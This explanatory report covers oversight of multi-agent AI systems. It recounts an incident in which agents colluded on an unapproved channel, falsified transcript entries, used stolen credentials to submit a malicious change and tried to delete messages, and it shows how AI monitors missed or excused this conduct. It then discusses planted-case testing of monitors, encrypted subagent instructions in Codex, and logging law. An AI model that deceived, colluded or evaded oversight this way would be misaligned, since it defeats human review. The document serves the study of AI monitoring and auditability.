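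OpenAI responded with a much larger set of transcripts. This time, the search for the writers of 100 messages found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For six more it found the agent but not the action, and one message remained unexplained. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the channel. They estimate that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the channel's activity, because some ended early or had gaps. With a sample of 100, finding 99 writers is consistent with a true share as low as about 95%, and finding 93 actions is consistent with anything from 86% to 97%.

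The method of selection greatly affected what the investigators learned. OpenAI had assembled the early set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a form of risk-based sampling. It chose the later, larger set mainly by whether the agent had contact with the channel, regardless of what the agent did there. According to Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, the investigators' understanding of what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" with the larger set. They learned only then that one agent had coordinated much of the work and that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries.

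With the fuller set, even small random samples became useful. The investigators drew 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from that coordinator. This puts the share of all agents between 15% and 49%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the coordinator had wide influence.

The test can't show whether the channel's record was complete, because deleted messages can't be sampled. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but found no case where they succeeded. Agents also communicated in other places, and the investigators could only estimate how much. According to OpenAI, this channel held at least 95% of the unapproved messages on the same system, a figure Wijk and colleagues consider plausible but did not check carefully.

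### What the AI readers did

An AI reader is a model that classifies, summarizes or searches other agents' messages for human reviewers. The investigators mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as their reader. They ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as trying to deceive people or trying to help other agents in ways that would leave the helper worse off.

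For each stretch of transcript, an AI reader listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening, and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. Another AI reader studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a summary. The investigators read the passages that seemed most important and a few they chose at random.

The AI readers made some basic mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model that sorted messages by purpose could not reliably separate two of its main categories, so the investigators merged them. A search for deception missed the falsified entries. A later search for tampering found them in at least 96 transcripts but missed some that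 the investigators knew about, so the true number is probably higher.

The AI readers were also too sympathetic to the agents they studied. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which consisted of the other agents on the unapproved channel.

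A plausible reason for this failure is that an agent's transcript consists largely of its own explanations, so a model that reads millions of tokens of them gets the agent's side in far more detail than anyone else's. In the pump order, if the supplier's agent writes twenty times that the buyer "won't mind" refurbished pumps, an AI reader might likewise report that the buyer had agreed to them.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 400 words a page, one person would need more than three days to read it all without checking any of it. Greenblatt describes the results as often incomplete, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

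GPT-5.6 Sol might also have deceived the investigators, who were relying on it even though it was behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Cotra thinks the model did not deceive them, though they have no way to confirm this.

### Whether the AI readers were worth using

Wijk and colleagues reply that, without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also say that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Both statements are probably true. A human team would have needed decades of combined working time, and few companies would wait that long or give so many outsiders access.

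Albergotti concludes that using AI to fight AI "came up short" in this case. That seems right about AI readers as a safeguard, since these made serious errors even weeks after the attack and with three experts correcting them. But it is less fair to their use in an investigation, because they helped the investigators get a timeline, an account of how the agents organized themselves, and an estimate of how much evidence was missing. The investigators could not have produced any of these by reading 24 novels' worth of transcripts themselves.

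Another objection, which Sloan makes in *digital pantograph*, is that a language model answers the questions it receives, while a person who reads the documents also comes up with new ones. The history of the searches partly supports this, because the investigators added the search for tampering only after follow-up work on deception had found examples of it. But when they asked an AI reader to look for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents that nobody had asked about, although many of its claims did not hold up. An AI reader can therefore suggest new questions, but a person still has to work out which are worth pursuing.

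Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse because agents' ability to carry out large projects is growing faster than AI's usefulness for overseeing them. He also points out that these agents wrote and reasoned in ordinary language, which future agents may not do. The messages were already hard to follow without their context, and investigators would have much less to work with if the agents in a similar incident exchanged vectors instead of text.

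### Planting cases with known answers

A firm can measure how often its AI readers make mistakes by testing them on cases with known answers. It could copy a day's log, add 50 invented messages in which an agent exceeds its authority, and count how many the AI reader flags. If the reader flags 45, its sensitivity on such cases is about 90%, though with only 50 cases the true figure could lie between 78% and 97%. The firm should also add unusual but harmless messages to measure false alarms. It should use a copy because an agent might act on an invented message in the real log, and an auditor might later mistake the message for evidence.

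Investigators can sometimes test a method on answers already in the data. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case did not show when most actions took place, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test made the method look more accurate than it was. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and found that the estimates between known times were accurate to within a few minutes.

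Planted messages have the same weakness if they are easier to spot than real ones. Catching an invented message such as "I will now exceed my authority" proves nothing, and a capable model may recognize even a subtle one as fake. Real cases that people found earlier make better tests. In the Hugging Face investigation, the falsified entries that people already knew about happened to serve as such a test and showed that the search for tampering was missing cases.

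Planted cases could also show whether agents' justifications sway an AI reader. The firm would prepare two versions of each transcript with identical actions, one with the agent's justifications and one without. If the AI reader calls the delivery of 80 unapproved refurbished pumps "minor" with the justifications and "serious" without them, the justifications are influencing it. The firm could then have one AI reader judge the actions alone and another read the justifications. Removing the justifications everywhere would sometimes remove the only evidence that an agent knew it was breaking a rule.

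### Using different models

A second AI reader helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent. The firm can pass on a message if either reader flags it, or only if both do.

| Rule | Harmful messages passed on, out of 100 | Harmless messages passed on |
|---|---|---|
| One AI reader | 90 | 9,999 |
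| Either of two | 99 | 19,898 |
| Both of two | 81 | 100 |

Requiring both AI readers to flag a message would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 105 to about two, but it would also miss nine more messages. The benefit shrinks quickly when the AI readers make the same mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 harmless messages reach the reviewers instead of 100.

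Two copies of one model can easily share that many mistakes. The "approval from the board" remark shows the danger, since it came from an AI reader that was meant to check another's account. A model from another developer is a better choice, especially if the agents under review run on the first developer's model, because it is less likely to protect them. The two models may still have learned from much of the same text, so the firm should measure how often both fail on the same planted cases rather than assume their failures are independent.

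An outside model would have been harder to arrange in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or run the competitor's model on its own computers. An open-weight model would avoid that difficulty, but it might be less capable.

### Linking each claim to its source

An AI reader should also give the exact location of the evidence for every claim. A claim such as "The supplier's agent disclosed that the pumps were refurbished" is hard to check in a log of a million messages, but checking it takes a minute if it comes with the order number, the message number and the quoted sentence. A simple program can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in that message, which catches invented quotations.

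The program can't tell whether the sentence supports the claim, so a person has to check some of the links. If an analysis makes 2,000 claims, a reviewer could draw 100 at random and compare them with their sources. Four wrong claims among them would suggest an error rate of about 4%, and at most about 10%. The reviewer should also check every claim the main conclusions depend on, because a random sample could easily miss those.

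The investigators tried something like this. They asked the AI readers to write out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to judge, and they checked the most important claims by hand. This helped only up to a point, because a short passage from a transcript often made no sense without much of what came before it. A useful link should therefore also show the surrounding messages and definitions of any terms the agents coined.

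Links don't help with claims that something never happened. One of the twelve searches was for agents that tried to warn a human, and it found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that did. No passage in the transcripts can prove that nobody sent a warning, so the evidence has to be a list of what the AI reader searched, along with the share of planted warnings it finds. If it finds 90% of those, it would miss a single real warning 10% of the time. If there were three real warnings, it would miss all of them 0.1% of the time. Both figures assume that real warnings are no harder to recognize than planted ones, and the second also assumes that the reader misses each one independently.

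## Encryption, privacy and legal duties to keep records

A link from an AI reader's claim to the original message is useless if nobody at the firm can read the message. Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, ran into this problem in June 2026, when OpenAI began encrypting the instructions a main agent sends to its subagents.

### Encrypted instructions in Codex

The part of Codex on the user's computer is open source. It runs the agents' commands and keeps a history, while the models run on OpenAI's servers. *Codex Is Still Open Source* compares a history entry from before and after the change. The task "Review the authentication changes and report regressions" appears as plain text in the earlier entry and as ciphertext, its scrambled form, in the later one.

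OpenAI merged the change on 5 June and released it on 8 June. It affects the message that starts a subagent, later messages to it, and follow-up tasks. OpenAI's servers encrypt the text before it reaches the user's computer. Codex stores the ciphertext and sends it back unchanged, and the servers decrypt it for the subagent's model. According to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), only OpenAI has the key.

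The encryption is part of the second version of Codex's multi-agent protocol, and the model a user chooses determines which version they get. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the models affected in mid-July. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* adds that OpenAI has apparently since switched GPT-5.5 back.

| Model | Instructions to subagents |
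|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | Encrypted, with no effective setting to turn it off |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three | Readable |
| GPT-5.5 | Encrypted at first, even for users who had turned the new protocol off; later readable again |

Users can still see when a subagent started, which commands it ran, which files it changed and what it reported. But if it deletes the wrong file, they can't tell whether the main agent gave a bad instruction or the subagent misunderstood a good one. Vaughan adds that security staff can't check whether the main agent passed on a password. The Decoder also reports that some tasks failed because the subagent's instructions could not be decrypted.

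Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, made the main complaint in *Regression* (2026), a bug report from 13 June. Remizov proposed that OpenAI keep the encryption but have the main agent write each task twice, once in encrypted form for the subagent and once in a readable field that stays on the user's computer.

According to Vaughan, an OpenAI contributor declined the requested changes and replied that the protocol "remains under development". OpenAI has not explained why it encrypts the messages. The Decoder suggests that it may want to stop rivals from training models on the messages, or to avoid storing readable text on its own servers. But privacy on OpenAI's servers is a poor reason to withhold the text from users, because users could keep a readable copy on their own computers.

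Little seems to have changed since. OpenAI's developer guide to multi-agent work now includes the GPT-6.2 models and still describes messages between agents as encrypted, though the sender and recipient remain readable. Summaries of the models' reasoning are also unavailable in multi-agent mode. Subagents can start further subagents with no fixed limit on depth, so a developer could see five levels of delegation and be unable to read any of the instructions. The guide covers OpenAI's programming interface and not Codex, so Codex could differ, but both use the same three kinds of message.

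Users have a few ways around the problem. In *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, Vaughan (2026) suggests using Luna, logging the still-readable task names, or telling the main agent to write a one-line summary before it starts a subagent. The summary is only the agent's own account, and the agent may omit it. In *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, Vaughan also recommends making Codex ask for approval, saying that the request shows the text before encryption. That probably doesn't work, because the text is already encrypted when Codex receives it.

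### Keeping outsiders out, or the operator

Most encryption causes auditors no trouble. With encryption in transit, such as a secure web connection, the buyer's computer encrypts the pump order its agent sends, and the supplier's computer decrypts it. Anyone who intercepts the message sees only ciphertext, but both firms can log the text. With end-to-end encryption, which many messaging apps use, even the company that relays a message can't read it, but the people at both ends can. A firm can also encrypt its stored logs with its own key, so that someone who steals a disk can't read them.

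Unlike a messaging app that hides messages from the company in the middle, Codex lets that company read the instructions and hides them from the user whose computer carries out the resulting commands. If the buyer's purchasing agent worked this way, the buyer's auditor could see in its history that it had asked the budget subagent a question and received the answer "approved", but not whether the question was about 19,500 euros or 1,950.

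An investigator may need help from both the developer and OpenAI to recover the text. Sample code in OpenAI's guide uses a setting that tells OpenAI not to store the exchange. A developer who uses this setting may have the only copy of the ciphertext, while OpenAI has the only key.

### Who holds the readable copy

A firm that wants its logs to be both secret and auditable can divide access to them in several ways. Suppose the buyer chooses one of these for its own log of the pump order.

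| Design | Who can read the order | Who can block an audit | What a breach would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable copy for the operator | The buyer's authorized staff | The buyer | Every stored message |
| Copy sealed under a third party's key | Nobody, until the key holder opens it | The key holder, or the buyer by deleting the copy | Only envelopes, unless the thief also gets the key |
| Hash now, text on demand | The buyer, and later an auditor | The buyer | Nothing readable if the thief takes only the hashes; everything if the thief gets into the buyer's own store |
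| Envelopes kept longer than content | The buyer's staff, until the content expires | The buyer, and after the expiry date nobody can audit the content | Recent messages and years of envelopes |

In every design, the company that runs the model can also read the text while the model is working on it.

A readable copy is the most useful option for finding faults, because the buyer's staff can open it immediately. In Remizov's version, however, the main agent writes both the encrypted task and the readable copy, and Codex can reject an empty copy but can't check that the two match. OpenAI's servers can decrypt the task, so they could compare the two and sign the copy if it matches. Remizov also limits the two together to 8 KiB, which leaves room for roughly 600 words of instructions and may not be enough for a complicated task.

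To seal a copy, the buyer's software encrypts each message with a new random key, encrypts that key so that only the third party can recover it, and stores both results. The third party never receives the messages unless somebody needs to open them. It could still refuse, go out of business or lose its own key. Splitting the key among three organizations, so that any two can open a message, reduces this danger. If each has a 5% chance of being unavailable, independently of the others, an audit fails with probability

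3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

instead of 5% with a single key holder. A thief would also have to break into two organizations. But nobody can see whether a sealed copy contains the real order or nonsense, so the key holders should regularly open a random sample and compare it with what the receiver got.

With hashes, the buyer gives an outsider only the hash and hands over the text if there is a dispute. The buyer can also hash each field separately, together with a random number that makes guessing the field's contents impractical. It can then reveal that it agreed to 80 refurbished pumps without revealing the price. This design depends heavily on the buyer's cooperation, because an outsider can't tell whether a firm that claims to have lost the text is hiding it. The contract could provide that if one side can't produce a message, the other side's copy counts as correct.

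Keeping content for a shorter time limits the damage from a breach. At a million messages a day, a firm would hold the content of 365 million messages if it deleted content after one year, and about 2.2 billion if it kept it for six. The envelopes that remain after deletion show that a message existed, but not whether it mentioned refurbished pumps. Envelopes can still reveal sensitive information, since anyone who sees a firm's agents suddenly exchange hundreds of messages with a bankruptcy lawyer's agents could guess that the firm is in financial trouble.

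### Logs under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act deal directly with logs. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it | Build a system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
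| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The retention period must be at least six months and must suit the system's purpose. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can require a different period.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that postpones them came into force on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies. In *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, published on 24 July, Vaughan warned that the deadline was nine days away, but the EU published the postponement that same day.

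The pump order would not be covered even then, because buying pumps is not a high-risk purpose, but a recruitment system would be. Suppose its main agent tells a subagent to reject every applicant with a gap in their employment, and the system turns away parents who are returning to work. Article 12 does not mention messages between agents, but it calls for a record of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and this instruction seems to qualify. A provider could still argue that logging each rejection and the stated reason is enough.

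Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and it specifically requires recording input data only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Vaughan overstates the law by reading the article as requiring recorded inputs and "full traceability". The law also classifies a system by its own intended purpose, and a tool that writes a medical device's software is not part of the device. Vaughan's claim that a coding tool is clearly high-risk if a team uses it to write such software is therefore doubtful.

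The words "under its control" create a problem for encrypted messages. If a company builds its recruitment system on a service like OpenAI's, it controls the ciphertext but not the readable text. It could keep every log for six months and still be unable to explain why it rejected a candidate. That is harder to defend under Article 13, which requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Vaughan puts the maximum penalty at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

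### Unrecorded messages at US brokers

US brokers have a much broader duty, which has been in force for decades. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep communications that relate to their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. Brokers can store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that tracks every change and can restore the original. Either way, they must be able to produce a copy that people can read.

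| | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | Communications relating to a broker's business |
| What firms must keep | Automatically recorded events | The messages themselves |
| Minimum period | Six months | Three years |
| Applies | From December 2027 at the earliest | Now |

The rule also requires a broker that keeps electronic records to have a senior officer or an outside company promise regulators to provide the records if the broker doesn't. This resembles the design in which a third party holds a key, except that the outside company needs access to the records themselves.

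Employees have often avoided the recorded systems by using WhatsApp or personal text messages. In December 2021 the brokerage arm of JPMorgan, whose supervisors had also used unrecorded channels, agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. By September 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms in similar cases and imposed over $2 billion in penalties, and the derivatives regulator had imposed more than $1 billion. The firms were penalized for failing to keep the records, whether or not the messages concealed other wrongdoing.

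The rule makes no exception for communications written by software, so an offer from a broker's AI agent to a customer should count. It is less clear whether the rule covers a request from one subagent to another to compare two prices. If it does, a message history stored as ciphertext would not satisfy the requirement for a readable copy.

A broker can supervise its agents' channels more easily than its employees' phones, because it can block all agent network traffic that does not pass through a recorded gateway. It should test the block, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated but were not.

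### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

These laws place duties on whole companies, but running a group of agents usually involves several companies. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, suggests how to divide the work of making agents auditable.

| Who | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans; give users a way to inspect what agents did |
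| Deployers | Adapt the logging to how they use the agents; protect the logs from alteration; set up alerts |
| Whoever runs the orchestration | Keep the records consistent across agents and organizations |

In the Codex case, OpenAI develops the agent and controls how instructions pass between its models. The user is responsible for the deployer's tasks but can do only some of them. They can protect ciphertext from alteration easily enough, but their software can't alert them to a dangerous instruction it can't read.

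The Consensus refers to an earlier OpenAI paper, which recommends giving users a ledger of an agent's actions so that they can check its work without approving every step. Codex still provides most of this ledger, because commands and file changes remain readable. But a list of actions does not show who asked for them, which is often the main question with subagents.

The Consensus also describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, protected against tampering and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This is a reasonable goal, but Article 12 of the AI Act explicitly requires only automatic recording of relevant events. A company that wants readable instructions from its supplier should therefore require them in the contract, which should also state how quickly the supplier must provide them and for how long after the service ends.

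### The case against keeping everything

The pump order contains little personal data beyond a manager's name and perhaps a lorry driver's phone number. An agent that answers email reads far more, including messages from people who never agreed to deal with an agent. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* warns that users of encrypted messaging may be unable to protect a conversation if the other person has turned on an AI assistant. If the assistant's operator logs every prompt in full, a private message can stay in its archive for years.

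European data protection law requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can often demand that a firm erase their data. To reconcile this with a log that nobody may alter, a firm can encrypt each person's messages under a separate key and compute the log's hashes from the ciphertext. Destroying the key then makes the messages unreadable, even in old backups, and leaves the hash chain intact. Like any other deletion, destroying a key needs its own log entry, with a reason and the approver's name.

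Logs also attract thieves. If one message in 10,000 contains a password, a system that logs a million messages a day will archive 36,500 passwords a year. The logging software can replace each password with a label, such as "warehouse password, version 3", before it writes the entry, so an auditor can still tell which password the agent used. The software will miss some, so the firm should also change passwords regularly and restrict access to the archive.

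Trade secrets are harder to deal with. The way a main agent divides up a job may be valuable, and a rival could use thousands of examples to train its own model. The Decoder points out that people already suspect the Chinese company Zhipu AI of training GLM-5.2 on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that instructions differ from reasoning, which OpenAI already hid, because an instruction directs another agent to act. This argument is strong when the agent acts on the user's computer and can delete their files. A supplier that won't show customers the instructions could at least seal a copy for an independent auditor, though this would be too slow for everyday debugging.

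Employees also have reason to worry, because a full log of what they ask their agents can show who works slowly, who is looking for another job and who asked about sick leave. They would have no way to check whether an employer kept a promise to use the log only for audits. A better safeguard is to require a case number and a second person's approval before anyone opens the content, and to record each search in a log that employees' representatives can inspect.

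Much of the conflict disappears if a firm stops treating the log as one thing with one deletion date. For the pump order, which has no AI Act minimum, the buyer might choose these periods:

| Part of the record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed terms and approvals | Three years | Covers a two-year warranty and a year to settle claims |
| Envelopes and hashes | Three years | Show which messages existed and let an auditor check surviving copies |
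| Other messages | One year | Help explain disputes about delivery and quality |
| Prompts and reasoning | Six months | Useful for finding faults, but likely to contain the most private material |

If the 80 refurbished pumps fail after 18 months, the buyer can still prove what warranty it agreed to, but the records of the negotiation that led to it will have been deleted. Any complaint should therefore stop both companies from deleting anything connected with the order. The buyer's agent can automatically send the supplier's agent a notice to stop deletion, and each company should log when it received the notice.
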